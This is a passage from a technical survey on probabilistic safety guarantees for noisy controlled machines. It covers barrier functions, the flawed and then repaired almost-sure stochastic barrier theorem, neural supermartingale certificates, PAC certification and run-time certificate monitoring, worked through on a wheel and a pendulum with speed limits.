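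How long this takes depends very strongly on the limit. Grebenkov (2014), in *First Exit Times of Harmonically Trapped Particles*, reviews the mathematics for a particle held by a spring in a warm fluid, whose position follows the same equation as the wheel's speed. For a wheel that starts at rest, the mean time until it exceeds the limit is approximately

$$\frac{J}{b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\kappa}}{\sqrt{\kappa}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{bJ\omega_{\max}^2}{\sigma^2},$$

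when $\kappa$ is large. For the example wheel, Grebenkov's full formula gives:

| Speed limit | $\kappa$ | Mean time to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 rad/s | 4 | 27 seconds |
| 2 rad/s | 16 | 24 days |
| 3 rad/s | 36 | 20 million years |
| 4 rad/s | 64 | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |

The critical energy level $c^* = \tfrac12J\omega_{\max}^2$ still matters because $\kappa = 2bc^*/\sigma^2$ depends on it. The mean time to exceed the speed limit grows exponentially with $c^*$, by a factor of about 3,000 per joule. This exponential growth is an example of the Arrhenius–Kramers law, which *Non-Equilibrium Dynamics and First-Passage Properties of Stochastic Processes* (2025) derives for a particle escaping from an energy well under weak noise.

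A controller can greatly lengthen or shorten the mean time for the wheel to reach its speed limit. If the limit is 2 rad/s, braking with $u = -\omega$ doubles the effective friction and raises the mean time from 24 days to about 200,000 years. If the limit is 4 rad/s, a steady torque of 2 N m keeps the wheel turning at about 2 rad/s, halfway to the limit. This replaces $\kappa$ with $\kappa/4$ in the exponent of Grebenkov's result for a particle under a constant force, and the mean time drops from 2 × 10¹⁹ years to about 47 days. The mean time for a wheel near rest is therefore a poor guide to the mean time for a wheel that a motor keeps turning.

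No controller with limited torque can reduce the chance $p$ to zero. Steinhardt and Tedrake similarly note that machines that are stable only near their target eventually fail with probability one under Gaussian disturbances.

Cutting off the Gaussian model's tails and returning to the theorem for bounded disturbances does not work well. The extreme tails are doubtful, since no physical torque is infinite, and something else will surely happen to the wheel within 10¹⁹ years. But the bounded theorem has to allow for a constant push at the cutoff. Averaged over steps of 0.01 s, the random torque in the example has a standard deviation of 5 N m, so a cutoff at six standard deviations means a constant push of 30 N m, which would drive the wheel to 30 rad/s. The actual noise keeps changing sign and rarely takes the wheel past 1 rad/s. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of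 Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, likewise call worst-case methods overly conservative even when random disturbances are bounded.

### A bound for a finite time

Most machines need a guarantee for a mission or a working day rather than forever. Suppose that $V$ is an energy function that is never negative, and that its average growth rate is at most $k$ at every state where $V < M$. If $V$ starts at $V_0$, then

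$$P(V \text{ reaches } M \text{ within time } T) \le \frac{V_0 + kT}{M}.$$

To prove this, we treat the machine as frozen once $V$ reaches $M$. Then the average of $V$ over all possible runs at time $T$ is at most $V_0 + kT$. If a fraction $p$ of the runs has reached $M$, those runs contribute $pM$ to the average, and the others contribute at least zero because $V$ is never negative. So $pM \le V_0 + kT$.

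*Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (Steinhardt and Tedrake, 2011) proves a version of this bound and traces it to Harold Kushner's work in the 1960s. Earlier barrier certificates for random systems required $k = 0$, which makes $V$ a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected future value is never above its present value. The bound is then $V_0/M$ for all time. The wheel's energy cannot meet this requirement because, at rest, the motor's power $u\omega$ is zero whatever the torque, while the noise still adds 0.125 W. The paper also notes that for sufficiently smooth dynamics, no supermartingale of this kind exists unless the noise vanishes near the target. Allowing $k > 0$ solves this problem, but the bound then weakens as $T$ grows.

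For the wheel, the average growth rate of any smooth function $V(\omega)$ is

$$V'(\omega)\,\frac{u - b\omega}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2J^2}\,V''(\omega).$$

Suppose the wheel starts at rest, the motor is off, and the engineer wants a guarantee for 10 seconds. With $V = \tfrac12\omega^2$, the physical energy, the growth rate is $0.125 - \omega^2$, so $k = 0.125$. The level is $M = 8$, and the bound is

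$$\frac{0 + 0.125\cdot10}{8} \approx 0.16.$$

With $V = \exp(2\omega^2)$, the growth rate is $(0.5 - 2\omega^2)\exp(2\omega^2)$, which is largest at rest, so $k = 0.5$. The function starts at 1 and reaches $e^{32}$ at the speed limit. The bound is now

$$\frac{1 + 0.5\cdot10}{e^{32}} \approx 8\times10^{-14}.$$

Both functions describe the same set, the speeds up to 4 rad/s, and both results are correct for the same wheel. Powers of the speed fall in between:

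| Function $V$ | Growth rate $k$ | Value at 4 rad/s | Bound for 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12\omega^2$ | 0.125 | 8 | 0.16 |
| $\omega^4$ | 0.14 | 256 | 0.0055 |
| $\omega^8$ | 0.49 | 65,536 | 0.000075 |
| $\exp(2\omega^2)$ | 0.5 | 8 × 10¹³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The actual probability, estimated from the mean time above, is about 10⁻²⁶. Physical energy gives a loose bound because the proof uses only the average energy. An average of 1.25 J could mean that 84 percent of runs have no energy and 16 percent have 8 J. The exponential function is so large at the speed limit that even a tiny fraction of runs there would push its average above 6.

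Without noise, replacing $E$ with a steeper function of $E$ would change nothing, because the proof depends only on the level sets. With noise, the function's curvature enters the growth rate, and its steepness determines how tightly its average bounds the probability of rare events. Physical energy still identifies the right set for the wheel, but it can give a poor bound on the probability that the wheel leaves that set. This bound reaches 1 after 64 seconds and so guarantees nothing, while the exponential function's bound is still only 2 in 10 million after a year.

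The bound also improves if the proof uses more information about the growth rate. *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (Santoyo, Dutreix and Coogan, 2019) lets the permitted growth fall as $V$ rises. For the wheel's physical energy, this accounts for friction but only lowers the 10-second bound from 0.16 to 0.14. The gain is larger over longer times. At 100 seconds, the paper's bound is 0.79, while the simpler one is useless.

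Ghanbarpour, Berger and Sankaranarayanan, in *Controlled Supermartingale Functions for Stochastic Differential Equations*, instead allow $V$ to grow in proportion to its value. If its average growth rate is at most $\lambda V$ for a constant $\lambda \ge 0$, the probability is at most $e^{\lambda T}V_0/M$. The function $\exp(4\omega^2)$ meets this condition with $\lambda = 1$, because its average growth rate equals $V$ at every speed. The bound for 10 seconds is $e^{10}/e^{64}$, or about 4 × 10⁻²⁴, which is within a factor of a few hundred of the actual probability. A coefficient above 4 makes the result worse, because noise then outweighs friction at high speeds.

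Finding such a function is harder for machines with more state variables. Steinhardt and Tedrake use sum-of-squares optimization to search for functions of the form $\exp(\tfrac12x^\top Sx) - 1$, where $S$ is a symmetric matrix. Ghanbarpour and colleagues agree that exponential functions give sharper bounds, but use polynomials because exponential ones are difficult to compute.

Steinhardt and Tedrake's examples show that a computed bound can be far above the actual risk. They considered a pendulum balancing upright under random disturbances and bounded the chance that it tilts by more than 30 degrees within an hour. The bound was below 1 in 1,000 for a fairly large set of starting states. The chance estimated from a linear model was about 1 in 10 billion for the best starting states. The difference matters less if the engineer only wants to know which starting states give, for example, a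 99 percent chance of success, because the certified region was not much smaller than the estimated one.

Their results were more uneven for a *rimless wheel*, a set of spokes that rolls down a slope and serves as a simple model of walking. The wheel fails when it stops. They could prove that the chance of failure stays below one half for 12,647 steps when they approximated the random slope by Gaussian noise in the equations, but for only 50 steps when they represented the slope more exactly by adding it as a state variable. An earlier calculation on a grid of states had given a mean time to failure of 643,600 steps.

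Another approach, from Liu and colleagues, is to bound how far a noisy trajectory is likely to stray from the noise-free one, shrink the safe set by that distance, and then verify the noise-free system on the smaller set with any ordinary method. This is easy for the example wheel if its torque follows a fixed schedule, because the deviation from the noise-free speed then behaves like the speed of an unpowered wheel starting at rest. By the exponential bound, the chance that this deviation reaches $r$ within 10 seconds is at most $6e^{-2r^2}$. The wheel therefore stays below 4 rad/s with a probability of at least 99.9 percent if its noise-free speed stays below 1.9 rad/s. Lowering that limit by 0.7 rad/s, to 1.2 rad/s, makes the bound on the failure probability a thousand times smaller, or one in a million.

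### A theorem that promised certainty

For a time, control researchers had a theorem that seemed to offer much more. Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extended control barrier functions to systems with Gaussian noise. As before, the safe set consists of the states where $h \ge 0$. Under noise, $h$ changes according to

$$dh = \mu\,dt + s\,dW,$$

where $\mu$ is its average rate of change, including the correction from Itô's lemma, and $s$ is the strength of its random part. Clark's theorem stated that if the controller keeps

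$$\mu \ge -h$$

throughout the inside of the safe set, the system stays safe forever with probability one. This is the condition that the run-time filter enforces, with $\dot h$ replaced by its average and $\gamma = 1$.

The unpowered wheel is already a counterexample to the theorem. With a limit of 1 rad/s, the critical level is 0.5 J and $h = 0.5 - E$. The average rate of change of $h$ is $\mu = 2E - 0.125$, and $\mu + h = E + 0.375$ is always positive, so the condition holds everywhere. Yet the wheel exceeds 1 rad/s after an average of 27 seconds.

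Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, noticed that the theorem conflicted with another published result and gave an example of a system that can escape. Clark and two colleagues then published a correction, *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), which lists five later papers that had relied on the guarantee.

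Their counterexample is Brownian motion with no controller. Let $dx = dW$, and let the safe set be $x \ge 0$, with $h = x$. The average rate of change of $h$ is zero, which is greater than $-h$ wherever $h$ is positive, so the theorem implies that $x$ never becomes negative. But Brownian motion is as likely to go down as up. If it starts at 1, it has a 32 percent chance of crossing zero by time 1 and a 92 percent chance by time 100.

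The original proof divides time at the moments when $h$ crosses a chosen threshold and shows by induction that the required inequality holds on each resulting interval. The proof fails because these intervals may not cover all of time. A smooth path that crosses the threshold moves away before it can return, but Brownian motion crosses it infinitely often in the first instant after touching it. The infinitely many intervals then all fall within that instant, so the induction doesn't reach any later time.

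### The repaired condition and its cost

So and colleagues also show what it takes to be safe with probability one. Consider $B = 1/h$, which goes to infinity as the state approaches the boundary. By Itô's lemma, its average growth rate is $-\mu/h^2 + s^2/h^3$. They require this rate to be at most $\alpha(h)$, where $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Multiplying by $h^2$ and rearranging gives

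$$\mu \ge \frac{s^2}{h} - h^2\alpha(h).$$

For a machine on which $h$ has a maximum, such as the wheel with $h = c^* - E$, the finite-time bound explains why this works. The average growth rate of $B$ is then at most some constant $k$, so the chance that $B$ reaches $M$ within time $T$ is at most $(B_0 + kT)/M$. The state can leave the safe set only if $B$ passes every value of $M$, however large. The bound goes to zero as $M$ grows, so the chance of leaving within time $T$ is zero for every $T$. For the general case, So and colleagues use a different proof, which avoids the faulty induction.

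The new term $s^2/h$ grows without limit near the boundary because the average motion has to offset the noise there. When the state is a distance $h$ from the boundary, noise of strength $s$ typically takes a time of about $h^2/s^2$ to move it that far. The average motion must carry the state back by a comparable distance in the same time, which requires a rate of about $s^2/h$. This rate doubles when the distance to the boundary is halved.

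The push must grow fast enough near the boundary, even if it grows without limit. In an example from So and colleagues, the noise has constant strength $s$ and the average motion is proportional to a power of $1/h$. If that motion grows only like $1/\sqrt h$, the state still has a positive chance of reaching the boundary, even though the push becomes infinite there. If it is at least $s^2/(2h)$, the state never reaches the boundary. The repaired condition requires about twice this minimum, which is somewhat stricter than necessary, but any condition that keeps the state from the boundary must require growth at this rate.

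On the example wheel, take $h = 4 - \omega$ to guard the upper speed limit. The term $h^2\alpha(h)$ is negligible near the limit, so friction and the motor together must resist the motion with at least $0.25/h$ N m:

| Speed | Resistance required | Supplied by friction | Braking torque needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 rad/s | 2.5 N m | 3.9 N m | none |
| 3.99 rad/s | 25 N m | 4 N m | 21 N m |
| 3.999 rad/s | 250 N m | 4 N m | 246 N m |

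A 2 N m motor cannot satisfy the condition at speeds above about 3.96 rad/s. A motor a hundred times stronger could satisfy it slightly closer to the limit, but every real motor has a maximum torque and so fails at some speed below the limit. A digital controller would fail even with unlimited torque, because noise changes the speed between measurements by a normally distributed amount that can exceed any margin.

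*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a system that has one state variable, $\dot x = x + u$, and must keep $x$ below 1. Without noise, the command only has to approach −1 as $x$ approaches 1. With any constant amount of noise, the corresponding condition requires the command to go to minus infinity. The paper proposes a milder condition that keeps the average of $h$ from falling but allows some probability of failure.

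Nishimura and Hoshino identify one other way to get certainty, which is for the noise to vanish at the boundary. This can happen in models where the noise strength depends on the state, but nothing makes the random torque on a wheel disappear at exactly 4 rad/s. They also point out that, unlike the ordinary barrier condition, a condition based on a function such as $1/h$ cannot bring back a state that has left the safe set. Because $1/h$ becomes infinite at the boundary, the condition gives the controller no usable command once the wheel is over the limit.

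## Probability bounds for learned controllers under noise

Noise can push a machine out of any sublevel set, so a proof for a learned controller has to bound how likely that is. The finite-time bound does this for a fixed period. Many tasks have no fixed length and end when the machine reaches a target, for example when a wheel has slowed down or an arm has swung up. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) introduced a type of energy function for such tasks, the *reach-avoid supermartingale*, and trained neural networks to serve as one.

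### Two levels instead of one

Suppose the machine should reach a target set without first becoming unsafe, with probability at least $p$. A continuous function $V$ of the state proves this if it meets four conditions:

1. $V \ge 0$ at every state.
2. $V \le 1$ at every initial state.
3. $V \ge 1/(1-p)$ at every unsafe state.
4. From every state outside the target with $V \le 1/(1-p)$, the expected value of $V$ after the next step is lower than its present value by at least some fixed $\varepsilon > 0$.

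For $p = 0.95$, the value at unsafe states must be at least 20, and for $p = 0.99$ it must be at least 100. For $p = 1$ it would have to be infinite, so the method cannot give that guarantee when there are unsafe states to avoid.

Unlike a Lyapunov function, $V$ may rise on any single step, as long as it falls on average. A run that starts at $V = 1$ can become unsafe only if $V$ climbs to 20, even though it tends to fall.

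The probability follows from an averaging argument like the one behind the finite-time bound. Imagine many runs from the same initial state. Stop each run that reaches the target and set its value to 0. Stop each run whose value reaches $1/(1-p)$ and set its value to exactly that number. Neither step raises the average, which therefore starts at 1 or less and never increases. If a fraction $q$ of the runs reaches the upper level, those runs alone contribute $q/(1-p)$ to the average, so

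$$\frac{q}{1-p} \le 1, \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad q \le 1-p.$$

The other runs must eventually reach the target, because each step lowers their average value of $V$ by at least $\varepsilon$ and $V$ cannot fall below zero. By the same reasoning, a run lasts at most $1/\varepsilon$ steps on average.

Without the exemption for target states in condition 4, the balanced wheel from the previous section has no useful certificate of this kind, because noise adds energy when the wheel is at rest. Suppose the wheel has the same friction and noise as before, the motor is off, and the speed limit is 4 rad/s. It starts at up to 1 rad/s, and the target is any speed up to 0.6 rad/s. The function $V = \omega^2$, twice the physical energy, changes at an average rate of $0.25 - 2\omega^2$, which is negative everywhere outside the target. Since $V$ is at most 1 at the start and 16 at the limit, there is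 at least a 93.75 percent probability that the wheel slows to 0.6 rad/s before it exceeds 4 rad/s. The steeper function $\exp(2\omega^2 - 2)$ also meets the conditions and lowers the bound on the failure probability to about $10^{-13}$.

Both guarantees end when the wheel reaches the target. If it keeps running after that, it will still exceed 4 rad/s eventually.

### The learner-verifier loop

We usually have no formula to try for $V$ when the controller is a neural network, so Žikelić and colleagues train a second network to represent it. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) explains that, in general, training needs only samples of the machine's behaviour, but checking the result requires the full model.

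The loop is counterexample-guided synthesis adapted to noise. It starts with a controller trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to reach the target and avoid the unsafe set. The *learner* then adjusts both networks to reduce violations of the conditions at a finite list of states, estimating the expected next value of $V$ by averaging over sampled disturbances. A final operation that outputs only positive numbers ensures condition 1.

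The *verifier* lays a grid over the state space. For conditions 2 and 3, it bounds $V$ over every cell that touches the initial or the unsafe set. Condition 4 is harder to check because it involves an average over the disturbances. The verifier divides the range of the noise into intervals, computes an upper bound on $V$ at the next state for each interval, multiplies it by the interval's probability and adds the results. This requires a known noise distribution that is either bounded or made up of independent components.

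The verifier computes this average only at the grid points, so it needs a margin for the states in between. The margin comes from *Lipschitz constants*. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a difference between two inputs. Let $L_V$, $L_\pi$ and $L_f$ be the constants of the energy function, the controller and the equations of motion, and let every state lie within a distance $\tau$ of a grid point. Moving from the grid point to the state changes $V$ by at most $L_V\tau$. It changes the command by at most $L_\pi\tau$, the next state by at most $L_f(1+L_\pi)\tau$, and the next value of $V$ by at most $L_V$ times that. It is therefore enough that at each grid point the expected next value is below

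$$V - \tau K, \qquad K = L_V\big(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1\big).$$

After a failed check, the learner trains on the offending states as well, and the verifier tries again with a finer grid.

The number of grid points depends on $K$ and, much more strongly, on the number of state variables. With $L_V = 5$ and the other two constants equal to 1, $K$ is 15. If $V$ falls by only 0.03 per step on average, $\tau$ must be below 0.002. This takes about a million grid points for two variables that each range from −1 to 1, and about 16 trillion for four such variables. Žikelić and colleagues therefore penalize large Lipschitz constants during training, which permits a coarser grid. Requiring a high probability makes these constants harder to keep small, because $V$ must then increase much more between the initial and the unsafe states. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic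 Neural Certificates* (2024) instead uses the logarithm of $V$, which has to increase only from 0 to 4.6 for $p = 0.99$.

Within three hours per run, Žikelić and colleagues verified probabilities of 93.3 percent for a linear system with two state variables, 92.1 percent for an inverted pendulum with noise, and 90.4 percent for steering past two obstacles. They compared these results with those from an earlier type of certificate, trained only to prove that the system reaches the target and then rescaled to derive a safety bound. The earlier type gave 47.9 percent for the pendulum and no bound for the obstacle task.

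Training the controller together with the certificate also helped. Verification failed on all three tasks when the researchers kept poorly trained initial controllers fixed. Letting the loop change the controllers as well gave 96.7 percent on the linear system and 80.9 percent on the obstacle task, but verification still failed on the pendulum.

### Certificates for stochastic differential equations

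These proofs cover a model that advances in steps. *Stochastic differential equations*, such as the wheel's equation with its Brownian torque, describe continuous motion, and a certificate for a stepped approximation may not hold for them. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina trained and verified the first neural certificates for such equations in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024). If a certificate $V$ is at most $\alpha$ on the initial states and at least $\beta$ on the unsafe ones, the chance of failure is at most $\alpha/\beta$.

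In continuous time, condition 4 requires the average growth rate of $V$ to be negative. This rate includes the correction from Itô's lemma, which depends on the second derivatives of $V$. ReLU networks have no second derivative at their kinks, so Neustroev and colleagues use smooth activation functions. Bounds on second derivatives are also much looser than bounds on $V$ itself, so the program often has to split cells further before it can prove the condition. Both of the paper's examples have two variables.

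*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification step by adapting certified training to systems with noise. A total shortfall of zero over all cells is itself the proof. To limit the number of cells, the program splits only those with the largest shortfalls and merges neighbouring cells that pass by a wide margin. It can train the controller at the same time, because the controller's parameters appear in the same bounds.

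They set a target of 95 percent for every system and reached it each time:

| System | State variables | Networks trained | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | certificate | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | certificate | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | certificate | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | certificate | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
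| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | certificate | 342,208 | 32 hours |
| Pendulum | 2 | both | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Lorenz system | 3 | both | 68,502 | 4 hours |
| XV-15 aircraft | 3 | both | 167,411 | 23 hours |

The Lorenz system is a standard example of chaotic motion. The XV-15 is a tilt-rotor aircraft that must go from near-hover to forward flight, and its safe set caps airspeed. In simulations, all four systems with jointly trained controllers (the fourth is another version of geometric Brownian motion) reached their goals safely in every run.

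Neustroev and colleagues' method was faster on the pendulum, taking about two minutes, but it ran out of memory on geometric Brownian motion with three variables. Kong and colleagues put the practical limit of their own method at around five variables. Going from four variables to five multiplied the running time by 27, and another increase by that factor would mean five weeks for six variables. The limit of five is optimistic because geometric Brownian motion is a simple system, with linear average motion and noise that vanishes at the origin. The aircraft, with only three variables, took almost as long as geometric Brownian motion with five.

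### The pendulum result as a speed guarantee

The pendulum in the first row of the table has a 0.15 kg weight on a 0.5 m arm. Its controller, a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, can command up to 6 N m, about eight times the torque that holds the arm horizontal. If only friction limited its speed, the arm would reach about 60 rad/s at full torque, so any lower limit depends on the controller. The noise alone would change the angular velocity by about 2 rad/s in one second.

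The guarantee covers every start in which the arm is within 45 degrees of hanging and moving at up to 1 rad/s. From any such start, the arm has at least a 95 percent probability of getting above the horizontal, at no more than 4 rad/s, without first entering an unsafe state. The guarantee has no fixed time limit and lasts until the arm first reaches the goal.

The speed limit set by Kong and colleagues' unsafe states depends on the arm's angle and direction of rotation. The angle is measured from upright and may range over a full turn in either direction. In the last quarter of each turn, the arm must not be turning outward at 10 rad/s or more. Everywhere else, the edge of the region under study, which also counts as unsafe, caps the angular velocity at 20 rad/s. An arm can therefore pass the bottom at 15 rad/s without entering the unsafe set. For a uniform limit of 10 rad/s, the engineer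 would have to count every faster state as unsafe and train a new certificate, and the same controller might not reach 95 percent.

A 5 percent failure rate is also high for a machine. An arm that swings up 100 times a day could break the speed limit five times a day on average and still satisfy the proven bound. The true rate may be far lower, as it was for the wheel.

The guarantee applies only until the arm reaches the target. Neustroev and colleagues' theorem has a second part about staying in the target forever, with its own pair of levels, but this part assumes that the noise vanishes at the target state. The noise on their pendulum is constant, so the arm will eventually leave the target, just as the wheel will eventually exceed its speed limit. Kong and colleagues removed the staying condition from their comparison.

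### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning often produces a candidate for $V$ as a by-product. Many training methods estimate a *value function*, the expected sum of future rewards, with a reward $t$ steps away multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some discount factor $\gamma < 1$. Abate, Contro and colleagues prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) that with suitable rewards this function encodes a certificate.

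In the simplest case, the machine receives a reward of 1 at every step in a target that it never leaves, and nothing elsewhere. Outside the target, the value $v$ of a state is then $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state. The expected next value is therefore $v/\gamma$, which is larger than $v$ wherever the target is within reach. The value rises on average as the machine approaches the target, so

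$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - v$$

falls on average, and it is never negative.

Abate and colleagues' theorems cover a wide range of tasks, including returning to a set of states again and again, but only tasks that the controller completes with probability one. That excludes keeping a speed limit forever under constant noise, but a weaker guarantee is possible. If exceeding the limit ends the run without reward, the probability of reaching the target safely is at least $(1-\gamma)v$, because each successful run contributes $\gamma$ to the power of its length, which is at most 1. For a machine that always reaches the target safely in 50 steps, the bound is 61 percent with $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95 percent with $\gamma = 0.999$.

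The experiments used small grid worlds with finitely many states, where the researchers could compute the value function exactly. A network trained on a continuous task only approximates the value function, and a small error can reverse the sign of a small expected decrease. A verifier would still have to check the network's approximation.

### Guarantees when the noise is unknown

All these certificates depend on a model of the noise. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) handle noise whose form is known but whose exact strength is not. They treat the unknown strength as an extra state variable that never changes, so one certificate covers every value in a given range. They tested this on random walks. For methods that divide the state space into cells, each unknown number would add a dimension.

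Two other approaches do without a noise model. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, certify a machine from observed transitions alone. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, test an existing certificate while the machine runs. Their probabilities refer to different things from the 95 percent above:

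| Method | What it assumes about the noise | What the probability refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate proved on every cell | A known distribution | How often a run reaches the target safely |
| Certificate fitted to sampled states | A known distribution | Confidence in the sample, and the share of states where the conditions may fail |
| One-step certification | Independent disturbances from one unknown distribution | Confidence in the sample, the share of good states, and the chance that the next step is safe |
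| Run-time monitoring | No known distribution, but the next state depends only on the present one | The chance of ever raising a false alarm |

Kong and colleagues use the second method to handle more than five dimensions. They train a network in the usual way, then fit its last layer so that the conditions hold at up to a million sampled states. For geometric Brownian motion with ten variables, this took about a minute and a half and gave a probability of 99.9994 percent. That is higher than the 95 percent from the full proof, but it holds only if the conditions are also true at the unsampled states. With a confidence of $1 - 10^{-9}$, the conditions fail on at most 0.013 percent of states, weighted by how often the program samples each region. In ten dimensions, a cube about 40 percent as wide as the whole region takes up only about that share of its volume, and many trajectories could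 pass through it.

Guarantees of this type are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Wu and colleagues' version needs neither the equations of motion nor a Lipschitz constant. For a system with two state variables, 15,053 observed transitions can be enough to conclude with 99.9999 percent confidence that at least 95 percent of the safe states have at least a 95 percent chance of being followed by another safe state. The number of transitions required depends on how many coefficients the certificate has, not directly on the number of state variables. But in their examples the number of coefficients doubles with each added variable, and seven variables required 114,253 transitions.

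Repeated observations from the same state strengthen the guarantee. A single transition from each of a thousand states established that 80 percent of states have at least an 80 percent chance of a safe next step. Observing ten disturbances per state raised the guaranteed minimum chance to 96 percent.

If the safe set contains all speeds up to the limit, this is a speed guarantee for one step, but it weakens quickly over several. Even if the machine visited only good states, a 95 percent chance of staying safe at each step would guarantee only a 0.6 percent chance of staying safe for 100 steps, which take one second on many controllers. The machine may also enter the 5 percent of states that the guarantee does not cover. Wu and colleagues suggest reapplying the guarantee at every step to assess risk as the machine runs, and acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe.

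### Monitoring a certificate during operation

A certificate that is valid for the model may not hold for the real machine, and a monitor can detect this. A single rise in $V$ is not enough to show that the certificate has failed, because $V$ has to fall only on average. Giacobbe and colleagues' monitor accumulates evidence by placing bets. It starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets at each step that $V$ will fall by less than the certificate requires. As long as the certificate's condition holds, no betting strategy can make money on average. By the same averaging argument that gave $p$, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The monitor raises an alarm at 20 units, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 percent, however long the monitor runs.

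In one example, a robot climbs a hill in 1 cm steps and slips back 1 cm a quarter of the time. If the monitor always bets half its money, then under the example's scoring a slip multiplies the money by 1.375 and a forward step multiplies it by 0.875. At the assumed slip rate, these factors average to exactly 1. If the robot instead slips half the time, the money typically reaches 20 units after about 32 steps.

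The monitor needs the machine's state at regular intervals and a limit, known before each step, on how far $V$ can fall, but not the noise distribution. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate still holds. In tests on a linear system whose controller had lost 5 percent of its strength, the condition failed at every step, but each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half of 50 runs. With a 20 percent loss, every version detected the problem in every run, after a median of 1,349 to 2,264 observations. At 100 observations a second, that is 13 to 23 seconds, long enough for a motor to take a wheel well past its speed limit.

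Violations confined to part of the state space are harder to detect, because good behaviour elsewhere hides them. The best version of the monitor gives more weight to past observations from nearby states. Across 18 altered settings of three control systems, it raised an alarm in 84 percent of runs, compared with 30 percent for a version that weights all past observations equally. For learned controllers with neural certificates, the alarm rates were 43 and 11 percent when the monitor tested only whether $V$ was rising on average.

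## When the model, the energy function or the measured speed is wrong

A monitor may need many observations to detect that a certificate no longer fits the machine. How much can go wrong in the meantime depends on which part of the proof the error affects. Containment still holds if the model's equations of motion are wrong, because it does not involve them, but invariance may fail because it depends on the true dynamics.

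### A pendulum shorter than its model

Suppose the designer of the pendulum with the 4 rad/s limit believes that the arm is 1 m long, and therefore uses

$$\hat E = \tfrac12\omega^2 + 9.81(1-\cos\theta)$$

with a level of 8 J. The arm is really 0.9 m long. Every state with $\hat E \le 8$ still has a speed of at most 4 rad/s, because the formula contains only the angle and the angular velocity. But a shorter pendulum swings faster. Gravity accelerates the real arm by $10.9\sin\theta$ instead of $9.81\sin\theta$, so without friction or a motor

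$$\dot{\hat E} = -1.09\,\omega\sin\theta,$$

which is positive whenever the arm is falling. An arm that starts at rest on the 8 J level, at about 79 degrees, passes the bottom at

$$\omega = \sqrt{\frac{2\cdot 8}{0.9}} \approx 4.22 \text{ rad/s}.$$

By then $\hat E$ has risen to 8.9 J. The set contains no over-speed state, but the arm has left the set.

Friction can hide the mistake. With $b = 0.2$, the same release peaks at about 3.96 rad/s, so a drop test would not reveal the mistake until friction decreased, for example after someone oiled the bearing.

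An error in the mass alone does not cause this problem. Gravity's pull and the arm's inertia are both proportional to the mass, so the mass cancels from the equation of frictionless, unpowered motion. A designer who assumes 1 kg for a 0.9 kg arm overestimates every energy, including the critical level, by the same factor and so gets the same set of angles and velocities. Friction still only removes energy, and even with a motor, the boundary condition $u\omega \le b\omega^2$ doesn't contain the mass. The mass does matter if the controller has to brake against gravity, as it does under a limit on kinetic energy alone.

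Containment is safe from model error only if the software computes energy from a fixed formula. If it instead tracks the arm's real energy by adding up the motor's work, as an energy tank does, invariance still holds because that energy obeys the power balance whatever the arm's length, but containment can fail. The real arm's critical level is $\tfrac12\cdot0.81\cdot4^2 = 6.48$ J, so at 8 J it can reach 4.44 rad/s, which is above the 4 rad/s limit.

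### Margins for a wrong parameter

To restore the guarantee, the engineer needs a lower bound on the length. Let $\hat l$ be the assumed length, $l \le \hat l$ the true one, and

$$e = \tfrac12\omega^2 + \frac gl(1-\cos\theta)$$

the real energy divided by the real moment of inertia. Without a motor, $e$ never rises. Since the assumed moment of inertia is 1 kg m², comparing the two functions term by term gives

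$$\frac{l}{\hat l}\,e \;\le\; \hat E \;\le\; e.$$

An arm that starts with $\hat E \le c$ therefore has $e \le c\,\hat l/l$ from then on, and $\tfrac12\omega^2$ can never exceed that value. The speed limit holds if

$$c \le \frac{l}{\hat l}\cdot\tfrac12\omega_{\max}^2.$$

If the arm is at least 0.9 m long, this gives 7.2 J. The margin is exact, because a 0.9 m arm that starts at rest on the 7.2 J level passes the bottom at 4 rad/s.

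The same number works with a motor if the controller adds no energy when $\hat E \ge 7.2$. Every state with $e = 8$ has $\hat E \ge 7.2$, so the motor cannot push $e$ past 8. The arm stays within $\hat E \le 8$, but it can leave the set $\hat E \le 7.2$ while falling, so that set is not invariant.

Lowering the level also unnecessarily reduces the permitted starting speed at the bottom to 3.8 rad/s. An engineer can avoid this by writing the energy function with the arm's shortest possible length and keeping the level at 8. With either method, the arm may start from rest at no more than 75 degrees. The engineer can instead keep the original set and have the motor brake the falling arm with up to about 0.9 N m. If the arm might also be longer than 1 m, the controller has to brake it on the way up too.

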